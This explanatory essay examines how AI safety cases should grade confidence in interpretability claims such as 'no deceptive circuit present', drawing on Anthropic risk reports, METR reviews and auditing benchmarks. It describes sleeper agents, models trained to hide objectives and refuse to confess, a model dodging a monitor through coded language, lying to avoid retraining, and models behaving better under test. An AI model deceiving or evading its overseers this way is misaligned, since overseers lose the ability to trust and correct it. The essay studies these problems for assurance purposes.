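# Confidence vocabularies for interpretability claims in AI safety cases

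## What is a confidence vocabulary, and what is a safety case?

A confidence vocabulary is a fixed set of words or grades for stating how far readers can rely on a finding, with published rules for when an author may use each one. Fields that must act on incomplete evidence have built several. The UN's climate panel attaches likelihood and confidence terms to its findings, the World Health Organization's cancer agency sorts substances and other exposures into hazard groups, and many writers of medical guidelines grade their evidence with a scheme called GRADE. Companies that build the most capable AI models now face a similar problem, as they have begun to argue in writing that a model is safe enough to release. Some of the evidence comes from inspecting the model's internal workings, with methods that are young and sometimes give wrong answers. Readers need to know how far they can rely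 on that evidence, in words that they and the writer understand the same way.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the idea's formal adoption by the British nuclear industry to 1965, and other industries followed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) links the spread of safety cases to a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, developers in sectors such as energy and transport had mostly assured safety by following set design rules, which critics said gave them little reason to think through the safety of their own systems. With a safety case, reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer presents a convincing argument that it is acceptably safe. Some critics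 think this method creates false assurance. *Safety cases for frontier AI* found little empirical evidence that it works, although most practitioners consider it effective.

Safety engineers commonly break a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts bearing on the claim. The argument is the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim, or lower claims to a higher one. A safety case also needs a scope, meaning the conditions under which it holds, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are switched on.

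A stripped-down case for an imaginary model M might run as follows.

1. Deploying M as a coding assistant inside one company does not pose an unacceptable risk.
2. M will not mislead the people who oversee it in pursuit of some aim.
3. M contains no deceptive circuit.

Each claim rests partly on the one below it, and the lowest rests only on evidence. Researchers searched M's internals for machinery of this kind and did not find any. A real case would have many more branches. The sample argument by Feakins and colleagues has two branches under its top-level goal of avoiding catastrophic impact. One deals with help towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other with deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing different ones.

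A deceptive circuit is a mechanism inside a model that makes it mislead its overseers in pursuit of an aim. This definition is loose, so anyone who claims "no deceptive circuit present" has to specify more exactly what would count as one. Even in its loose form, the claim is a good test for any confidence vocabulary, because much could depend on it and only interpretability provides direct support for it.

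### Evidence from inside a model

A language model processes text by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, through a series of layers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent and how the layers transform them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the main methods in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from the activations, such as whether the input expresses positive or negative sentiment. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, though later layers may never use it. To find out whether they do, researchers intervene by erasing or swapping some of the activations while the model runs and checking whether its output changes. A circuit is a set of network components, and the connections between them, that together carry out one behaviour. In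 natural-language readouts, a newer method, a second language model takes in the activations and writes a description of what they contain.

Readouts are the easiest of these methods to use and perhaps the easiest to over-trust. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The descriptions are connected to what the target model computes. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in one readout, converted the edited text back into activations, and used the resulting difference to steer the model halfway through a rhyming couplet. The model abandoned its rabbit rhyme about half the time. But the descriptions also contain false claims, which usually get the theme right and the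 details wrong. For example, given a passage that refers to a historical dynasty, a readout may name a king whom the passage never mentions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) have since reduced the number of false claims, and also found that extended training can make readouts worse at some auditing tasks.

Researchers can't look up which faults an ordinary model has, so they build models whose faults they know. A model organism, a term from biology, is a model deliberately trained to have a particular fault, so that researchers can test whether a method finds it. One well-known type, the "sleeper agent", behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, such as a statement that the year is 2024 instead of 2023. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues made a probe for such a model from pairs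 of short exchanges. In each pair, someone asks the model whether it is doing something dangerous, and the answer is "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. They used no examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour to make the probe. It still scored above 99% on a standard measure of separation, which means it would rank a random triggered input above a random ordinary one more than 99 times in 100.

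This result is striking, but it may not extend to faults that nobody planted. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute it to the difference between triggered and untriggered activations, which was large enough to show up along many directions in the activation space. An unplanted fault might produce a much smaller difference.

A complete account of a network's mechanisms would remove most of these worries, but it does not seem close. Producing one was long the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within about 18 months, including monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words. So for now, the evidence for a claim like "no deceptive circuit present" will come from partial tools with known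 failure modes.

### Defeaters

Safety engineers call a specific reason for doubt a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose safety case includes the claim that it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is written as an exception to that claim, "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes." An engineer can check a doubt this specific by measuring the wind at a given height, but couldn't check a general unease about drones.

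*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack. Suppose the developer of M claims that it contains no deceptive circuit. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a tester catching M lying about its test results to avoid retraining. An undermining defeater is a reason to think the evidence is unreliable, such as finding that half the examples used to train the probe had the wrong labels. An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but challenges the inference drawn from it. For example, a competent search may have found no deceptive circuit but covered only a third of the layers, so the conclusion about the whole model does not follow. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for a more demanding style of safety case, uses the term slightly differently, applying "undercutting" to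 any evidence too weak to justify the confidence required.

### What a grade can measure

Claims in safety cases tend to be stated without a level of confidence. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) give the example "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" and note that it leaves readers asking how confident they should be that it is true. They knew of no standard guidelines on how AI developers should assess this. Phrases such as "high confidence" are a natural addition to these claims, but they could refer to at least three different quantities.

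A confidence term could mean that a claim is probably true, that the evidence is good regardless of what it shows, or that the evidence firmly identifies a hazard. Terms of the first kind, such as "very likely", stand for a range of probability and are called likelihood terms. Terms of the second kind grade certainty of evidence. For example, the guidance note on uncertainty from the IPCC (2017), the UN's climate panel, bases "confidence" in a finding on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence. Terms of the third kind grade hazard. Feakins and colleagues explain that in safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, while risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A hazard grade therefore covers whether something can cause harm, but it doesn't cover how often harm will occur.

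Evidence that a model has a hazardous behavior can be strong even when the behavior is unlikely to occur and the evidence for that low probability is weak. For example, M might start lying to its overseers whenever it reads one particular string of forty random characters. If three outside teams reproduce the effect and trace the mechanism behind it, the evidence for the hazard is very strong. The probability that M will lie to an overseer next month may still be tiny, because nobody types forty random characters by accident. But the evidence for that probability may be poor if the developer has only a week of usage logs and an untested assumption that the string has not leaked. An author could accurately rate the evidence for the hazard "high", the probability of a lie "low", and the evidence for that probability "low". If the author wrote only "high confidence", readers would have to guess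 which of the three was meant, and some would guess wrong.

A claim may also contain a probability. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case in which "unacceptable risk" means a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. The developer's confidence that M stays below that threshold is a separate number, which might be 60% or 99%. Barrett and colleagues note that developers can trade the strength of a claim against their confidence in it. A developer can claim that a system poses no cyber risk and accept lower confidence in the supporting argument, or claim only that the chance of losses above some figure is below some percentage and perhaps have higher confidence. Readers therefore need the exact wording of a claim to interpret its confidence grade.

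### Two senses of "calibrated"

The IPCC calls its terms "calibrated language", where "calibrated" means that each term has a defined range or rule. Any developer could meet that standard just by publishing a table that defines "highly confident" as a probability of at least 95%.

In its other sense, "calibrated" describes judgements that prove right as often as the person making them implies. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If such forecasts have failed one time in twenty, and the record is a fair guide to the future, the forecaster can justly claim 95% confidence in the next one. A developer can be calibrated in either sense without the other. The developer with the printed table has calibrated words, but its judgements would be miscalibrated if it were right about only seven in ten of the claims it labels "highly confident".

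Checking judgements requires a long track record. A forecaster who is right only 90% of the time will still get twenty out of twenty about one time in eight, so a perfect run of twenty is only weak evidence for a claimed accuracy of 95%. The number of claims needed grows quickly as the stated confidence rises. To show at the usual 95% confidence level that an error rate is below 1%, a reviewer would need about 300 independent claims in a row without a mistake (0.99^300 is just under 0.05). A developer that released a new model every week, with one such claim for each, would take almost six years to reach that number.

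Calculating a hit rate requires someone to eventually learn whether each claim was true. Weather forecasts can be checked the next day, but we may never learn whether a claim about a model's internals was true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when they used readouts to detect whether a model suspected it was being tested. They could not observe the model's actual beliefs, so they checked instead whether the readouts indicated suspicion more often on test transcripts than on real traffic, and less often after they made the tests more realistic. Both patterns held. This is a sensible substitute, but it doesn't provide the count of right and wrong answers needed for a hit rate.

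"No deceptive circuit present" is even harder to check. If nobody catches M deceiving anyone for a year, M may have no such circuit, the circuit's trigger may never have come up, or M may have deceived people without being caught. By then the developer will probably have replaced M with a model that differs from it in ways nobody has fully described, so findings about M may not apply to the new model.

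Model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted faults, can supply part of the missing record. Researchers could give an auditing team a hundred models, some with planted faults and some without, and ask the team to judge whether each has a fault and state its confidence. Because the researchers know the answers, they could then count how often the team was right at each level of confidence. This would measure the team's calibration on planted faults, but testing more of them would not show whether the team is equally well calibrated on faults that arise in ordinary training.

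## How do AI developers and researchers word their confidence now?

Anthropic publishes reports on whether its Claude models could contribute to a catastrophe. In the latest one, almost every step of the argument about misalignment includes a word such as "unlikely" or "low". Anthropic has no shared vocabulary for grading its confidence in these claims. Interpretability researchers have a related problem, since the strength of a claim in their papers often depends on a verb like "controls" or a noun like "mechanism".

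### Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers its models as of 15 July. One of its three main parts deals with misalignment in high-stakes settings, such as a model with wide access inside a company tampering with safety research. That part mostly concerns two models, Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal one called Model 2. Its argument has eight numbered claims. Claim 3, that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", is the closest to "no deceptive circuit present".

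Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) paraphrases Anthropic's definitions of those adjectives in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. Misalignment is "unknown" if Anthropic has no reason to think it likely exists. It is "severe" if it could contribute to one of the priority pathways to catastrophe in Anthropic's report, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It is "pervasive" if it occurs across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it. It is "context-dependent" if it needs conditions narrow enough for testers to miss, and Anthropic addresses this kind in Claim 4. The imaginary model M, which lies only after reading one forty-character string, would fall under Claim 4, so a developer could be right about Claim 3 and still have a deceptive circuit in its model.

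Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a specific computation inside the model. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave). Anthropic adds that this full understanding might require "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". Claim 3 is therefore about the model's internals, and nobody can yet check it directly.

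Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four lower claims, each with its own likelihood term:

- Claim 3.1: experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is "unlikely".
- Claim 3.2: experience with adversarially designed training, in which researchers set out to produce misaligned models, suggests that it is "somewhat unlikely".
- Claim 3.3: it is "somewhat unlikely" that the training of these particular models produced it.
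- Claim 3.4: it is "unlikely" given the alignment assessment, Anthropic's own investigation of how the models behave.

The conclusion is stronger than any of the four claims that support it, and whether that is justified depends heavily on how independent those claims are. They are not fully independent. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the oversight that Anthropic relies on. The wording also varies slightly among the four claims. The heading of Claim 3.3 leaves out "severe", so it also covers milder misalignment and is harder to support than it looks.

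### Words without numbers

Readers can rank "very unlikely", "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", but they can't tell how far apart the terms are. The definitions Mowshowitz lists all concern kinds of misalignment and harm. Neither those definitions nor the claims' headings give a number for "unlikely".

Anthropic's argument has the form of a calculation, so the missing numbers matter. It splits the risk into three types of misalignment (known, unknown pervasive and unknown context-dependent) and treats the risk from each as a product:

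risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left unmitigated

For unknown pervasive misalignment, the first factor is "very unlikely" (Claim 3), and the third is that catastrophic harm of this type is "somewhat likely to be mitigated" (Claim 6). Suppose the third means that 40% of the harm gets through. In ordinary English, "very unlikely" could mean one chance in ten, which would make the expected loss 4% of the harm that the misalignment would do with no mitigation. It could also mean one in a thousand, which would make the expected loss 0.04%, a hundred times smaller.

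Vague terms are also hard to dispute. Mowshowitz rejects Claim 6, arguing that if nobody has detected pervasive misalignment, nobody is likely to have mitigated it. He then softens the objection because Anthropic wrote only "somewhat likely", which "is not that likely". A stated probability range would show whether he and Anthropic disagree substantially about Claim 6 or hardly at all.

In one place, Anthropic separates how likely something is from how confident it is in that judgment. It rates the expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment as "low", and says it is less confident in this claim than in Claim 3. But readers still can't tell how confident that is, because Anthropic doesn't state its confidence in Claim 3.

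### The place of interpretability in Claim 3.4

Claim 3.4 depends on tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic argues that this "evaluation awareness" only partly undermines its assessment. Interpretability is relevant because researchers have used natural-language readouts to look for this awareness. Mowshowitz finds the readout evidence somewhat reassuring when he discusses the same worry under Claim 1, but he is more sceptical about Claim 3.4. He thinks evaluation awareness could undermine the assessment "quite a bit", and much more if the model is dangerously misaligned.

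His condition is important because the assessment exists to catch a dangerously misaligned model, which has the strongest reason to behave well under test. Evidence that ordinary models seldom suspect a test is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

The phrase "unlikely given our alignment assessment" covers behavioural tests, readouts and everything else in the assessment together. Readers can't tell whether removing the readouts would weaken the claim to "somewhat unlikely" or leave it unchanged. An engineer who later found a fault in the readout method would not know which word to revise.

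Anthropic also argues that its training has not fitted the models to the assessment. Such fitting would make good results less meaningful. The report itself includes an objection to this claim, from an instance of Mythos 5 that Anthropic gave access to internal messages, documents and code and asked to check the draft for omissions and misstatements. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the model's review noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A review by one of the models under assessment is weak evidence that all is well, but its criticisms deserve more weight because they name specific failures that staff could look up.

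### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's present wording goes back to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the models the company had deployed by summer 2025. The report found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The qualifier "not fully negligible" is useful because it rules out reading "very low" as zero for practical purposes, though it doesn't set a threshold for negligible risk.

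In February 2026 Anthropic again rated the risk "very low". The first two claims in its *Risk Report* (2026) from that month have topic titles, "Prior expectations" and "Alignment assessment", and a heading under the second is the unhedged "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals". By August Anthropic had rewritten most such headings as full statements, each with a likelihood term, so reviewers can now see how confident it is in each one, at least relative to the others.

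A separate report on Claude Opus 4.6, also from February, contains something closer to a definition. In it, Anthropic gave an example of when it would use "very unlikely", which was for harmful impacts from models that could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and worked only where people were heavily involved in reviewing their work. Readers can compare the current situation with this example, but the comparison goes out of date quickly. By August, according to The Next Web, Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases, so any use of "very unlikely" from then on needed a different justification.

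In August Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It cited recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, but added that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Senior staff argued for and against the change. Anthropic had become less sure of its estimate and expressed this by raising it. Anyone who compared only the two ratings would conclude that the models had become more dangerous. If Anthropic had used separate terms for likelihood and certainty, it could have kept "very low" and reported that it was less certain.

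Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating, and says this much uncertainty about the argument would justify it even for someone who accepted all the claims. He also notices that the claims were never consistent with a lower rating, because claim 8 puts the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at "low" and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic could have caught this by checking its terms against each other, even without defining them.

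Anthropic has also corrected one of its earlier ratings. Its February report put the risk from chemical and biological weapons at "very low". The company later discovered that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. Anthropic reviewed the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it has raised its rating of the February risk to "low". Defining the rating terms would not have prevented the mistake, because the February analysis left out the platforms.

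### METR's reviews

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these arguments. It usually judges separately whether Anthropic's conclusion is right and whether the report shows it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, give METR's view of the argument that contains Claim 3. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

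METR and Anthropic both call the risk "low" but disagree about what supports that word. In the product above, the risk can be small because misalignment is unlikely or because the model is too weak to do much harm if it is misaligned. METR relies largely on the second reason, which will weaken as models improve. If Anthropic reports "low" again next year for a much more capable model, that conclusion will have to depend more on Claim 3 and the evidence behind it.

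Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR drew the same distinction in its reviews of another threat, the automation of research and development. The February report had rated catastrophic risk from this source "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support that rating. In November, after METR had been given much fuller access to non-public data, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the August rating of "low" and found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early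 warning threshold.

### Claims in interpretability papers

Interpretability papers can overstate a finding without using a word like "likely". For refusal, a model's habit of declining harmful requests, "refusal is decodable from this layer" sounds similar to "this layer computes refusal", but the second claim requires much stronger evidence. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such statements using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose three rungs are observing a correlation, intervening to see what changes, and working out what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next, which the paper illustrates with refusal.

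| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations predict whether the model refuses | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often it refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism |
| For one harmful prompt that the model answered, a known change would have made it refuse | The change would have caused refusal in this case | The same change works on other inputs |

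Probes supply evidence of the first kind. So do automatic descriptions of what a feature represents, which researchers score by how well they predict when the feature is active. Joshi and colleagues point out that such scores can be high even for random structure. Circuit discovery supplies evidence of the second kind. If researchers disable a set of components and the behaviour changes on the prompts they tried, they have shown an effect of that intervention. They haven't shown that the behaviour depends on this circuit alone, although the phrase "the circuit for X" implies that it does.

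Joshi and colleagues compared the language of 186 claims with the causal strength of the methods behind them. They describe a recurring pattern in which researchers report purely correlational evidence in the language of interventions or of particular cases. A reviewer who copies a claim from a paper's abstract into a safety case may therefore copy an overstatement that adding a confidence grade will not fix. For example, "It is likely that this layer computes refusal" is still the wrong claim if the evidence is a probe, because a probe shows only correlation.

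Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for a different gap: unstated identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold before a result supports a causal conclusion. One of their examples is a well-known 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues, who traced a circuit in GPT-2, an early language model, by patching, or swapping activations. Their conclusion requires, among other things, that the circuit includes every pathway that matters and that patching doesn't switch on a dormant circuit that does the same job. Wang and colleagues did not state that their circuit included every such pathway. A year later, Makelov and colleagues showed how patching can mislead. They got the expected behaviour by changing activations along what looked like the right direction, but also by changing them along a direction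 at right angles to it.

Lin and Liu checked ten papers from four areas of interpretability research. None had a section setting out its identification assumptions. Six discussed some of these assumptions, and four mentioned none. No paper included a test that could have disproved its causal claim. Five treated a score, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim needed, and three more did so in part. The two that did not do this were both about how interpretability methods go wrong.

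Lin and Liu acknowledge that ten hand-picked papers coded by one person can't show how common the problem is. A dedicated section is a convention borrowed from econometrics, so its absence matters less than the use of scores in place of assumptions. Lin and Liu then had two people independently code thirty papers, and again found no dedicated section. But the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell whether the full papers had one.

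The disagreement between the two coders may be the more useful result for anyone designing a confidence vocabulary. Lin and Liu measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.56 for the type of claim an abstract made, but only 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. The coders often disagreed about whether an informal remark on limitations counted as disclosure. Reviewers asked to grade whether assumptions are stated would have the same disagreement unless the grading scheme defined what counts as stating them.

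### Proposals for shared wording

Both papers recommend describing a claim in more detail before anyone grades it. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to name the exact quantity a method estimates, the interventions they used and the alternative explanations the evidence leaves open. Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. This would help safety cases, because each listed assumption gives reviewers a specific defeater to check. Neither proposal covers how confident a reader should be after those checks.

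Two proposals from 2024 did involve grades. A post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, suggested that the field adopt the climate panel's terms. To adopt them, Anthropic would have to find another term for Claims 3.2 and 3.3, because the panel's scale includes "very unlikely" (a probability of at most 10%) and "unlikely" (at most 33%) but not "somewhat unlikely". It would also have to decide whether "at most 10%" is a strong enough statement about severe misalignment in a model it already uses.

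The other proposal came in an early report on AI safety cases, which rated interpretability arguments on a scale from weak to strong. Such a rating grades the certainty of the evidence, as METR's reviewers do when they accept a conclusion but fault the case for it. The ratings are now mainly of historical interest because they predate the natural-language readouts that Anthropic has begun to use.

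## What would it take to show that a model has no deceptive circuit?

If "deceptive circuit" is only loosely defined, two reviewers could look at the same mechanism inside M and disagree about whether it refutes the claim that M has no deceptive circuit. They may understand "deceptive" or "circuit" differently, or the mechanism may operate only on inputs that one of them considers out of scope.

### Taking the claim apart

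Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. They distinguish it from simpler kinds of deception using a scale adapted from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators but can't stop looking like a stick. An opossum plays dead in response to a threat, but only by instinct. Only the third example, a poker player's bluff, is strategic, because the player chooses it for what it will make an opponent believe and would play differently against an opponent who was sure to see through it.

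It can be hard to tell whether a language model is acting from strategy or habit. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have been planning to fool the monitor, or it may just have learned a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but they say that finding out would take further investigation.

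Whether M has a deceptive circuit can depend on the definition. If M lies only when it reads its forty-character string, the lying may well be a reflex. A developer using the strict definition could then find the mechanism behind those lies and still truthfully report that M has no deceptive circuit. Most readers of a safety case would feel misled. A broader definition avoids this problem but requires the developer to search for many more kinds of mechanisms.

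"Circuit" is hard to define because the usual tests don't pick out a single set of components. Researchers tend to accept a set as the circuit for a behaviour if it reproduces the behaviour on its own, or if disabling it removes the behaviour. Suppose M has two components, A and B, and either one is enough to make it lie. A and B each pass the first test, which gives two different circuits for one behaviour. Each fails the second test, because M still lies through the other component. A team that disabled components one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. It could test pairs instead, but a thousand components form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples.

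Even when researchers agree on the components, they can disagree about what the components do. For example, a part of M might become active when an overseer is likely to check the answer, but in the test data those might also be the tasks where accuracy matters most. One researcher could label the part "is anyone watching?" and another could label it "does this need care?". Both labels would fit every observation, but only the first suggests deception. This ambiguity is a bigger problem for the claim that no deceptive circuit exists than for the claim that "this circuit does X", because finding a harmless interpretation of each part doesn't rule out a deceptive one.

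The claim should also specify whether M "contains" a deceptive circuit if the circuit does nothing at present. A developer that caught M deceiving people and trained the behaviour away might leave such a circuit in place. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most of them appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

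Researchers also can't test every input. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows 10^50 possible prompts of just ten tokens, and researchers can record activations only on the prompts they run. Their methods don't fully explain even those prompts. The research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights July 25* reports that attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features inside a model influenced one another and the output on a particular prompt, can explain only a minority of prompts.

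Finally, the claim needs to name a version of the model, because a modest round of extra training or new instructions can make an earlier finding out of date. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, hidden behaviours such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Half of the resulting models got their behaviour from a single pass of training over 6,000 chat transcripts, only 3,000 of which showed it. The others were trained on documents about a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and they showed the behaviour when their instructions told them they were PRISM-4.

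A testable version of the claim might read: "In this release of M, with these instructions and on inputs like those from M's first month as a coding assistant, no set of components tracks what an overseer believes and changes M's answers to make that belief false." This is much narrower than "M contains no deceptive circuit", but it is still a negative claim about more inputs than anyone can check.

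### What an empty search is worth

If a researcher identifies a circuit in M and claims that it produces refusals, other people can disable it and see what happens. But the only evidence a researcher can offer that M has no deceptive circuit is a search that found nothing. The strength of that evidence depends on the method's miss rate, the share of cases where the fault is present and the method fails to find it.

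Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship. Let p be the prior, which is the probability that M has a deceptive circuit before anyone searches. Let m be the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of clean models in which the search "finds" a circuit anyway. Then:

P(circuit | nothing found) = p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f))

The numerator is the probability that M has a circuit and the search misses it. The denominator adds the probability of the other way to find nothing, where M has no circuit and the search raises no false alarm. For simplicity, we assume there are no false alarms, so f = 0.

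Suppose a developer tries its search on 30 model organisms, each with a planted deceptive circuit, and catches all 30. The miss rate could be zero, or it could be higher and the developer got lucky. If the miss rate is m, the chance of catching all 30 is (1 − m)^30. This chance falls to 5% when m is about 9.5%, so that is the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate.

The developer then searches M and finds nothing. With a prior of 10%, 100 out of 1,000 models like M would have a deceptive circuit. At a miss rate of 9.5%, the search passes 9.5 of those 100 on average, along with all 900 clean models. About 1% of the models that pass (9.5 of 909.5) therefore have a deceptive circuit. The table gives the same calculation for other miss rates and for a prior of 50%.

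| Miss rate | Chance that a circuit remains, from a 10% prior | Chance that a circuit remains, from a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 9.5% | 1% | 9% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% |
| 100% (a useless search) | 10% | 50% |

The conclusion depends heavily on the prior. After the same perfect score on the same 30 organisms, one reviewer is left with a 1% chance of a deceptive circuit and another with 9%. Nobody has a well-founded prior for this. But the search multiplies both reviewers' odds by the miss rate, so a developer could report that rate and let readers supply their own priors.

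Using the upper bound for the miss rate is deliberately cautious. A reviewer who started by treating every miss rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would expect a miss rate of about 3% (1/32) after 30 catches out of 30. At that rate, a search that finds nothing would lower a 10% prior probability of a deceptive circuit to about 0.3%. The upper bound seems more suitable for a safety case, where a mistake could do serious harm, but a developer should say which figure it is using.

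As with the track record of 300 correct claims, bringing the upper bound below 1% would take about 299 catches without a failure. The 299 organisms would also have to be independent tests, which is difficult to arrange. AuditBench has 56 models, but they share 14 behaviours, with four versions of each. If a method that catches one version of a behaviour tends to catch the others, a perfect score is closer to 14 independent successes than to 56, and the upper bound would be about 19% instead of 5%.

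A more serious worry is that real deceptive circuits may not resemble planted ones. If the search misses half of the real cases, the chance that a circuit remains after it finds nothing is 5% with a 10% prior and 33% with a 50% prior, even though the developer caught every organism it tested. The overall miss rate would be about 50% even if 55% of real circuits resembled the organisms and the search missed only the other 45% entirely.

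Testing hundreds more organisms of the same kind would barely help, and the developer would learn more from testing one new kind. With 299 catches instead of 30, the miss rate on the familiar 55% falls to 1%, but the overall miss rate only falls to about 46%. With a 10% prior, the chance that a circuit remains falls from 5.3% to 4.8%.

### How often do audits miss planted faults?

Researchers have run several tests of this kind, and their miss rates are much higher than 9.5%.

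In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it, then asked teams of researchers to work out what was wrong. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. With only four attempts, one failure is compatible with a miss rate as high as 75%. All four teams also studied the same model, so the result measures only how much teams vary on a single fault. A safety case requires evidence of how reliably a given team finds many different faults.

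Games with human auditors are slow, and players who have learned the answer can't play again, so researchers have started using AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that uncovered seven of ten behaviours planted in test models, a miss rate of 30% with an upper bound of about 61%.

AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours by training the models on either transcripts that demonstrate the behaviour or 40,000 documents that describe it. The models often disclosed the behaviour when asked directly, so the researchers trained them not to, using two methods of differing strength. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it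 also had one extra tool. After 25,000 tokens of investigation it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%, still a miss rate of 42%. That tool involved no interpretability. It had an auxiliary model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. With that 78% miss rate, a failed search would lower a 10% prior that the behaviour is present to only 8%.

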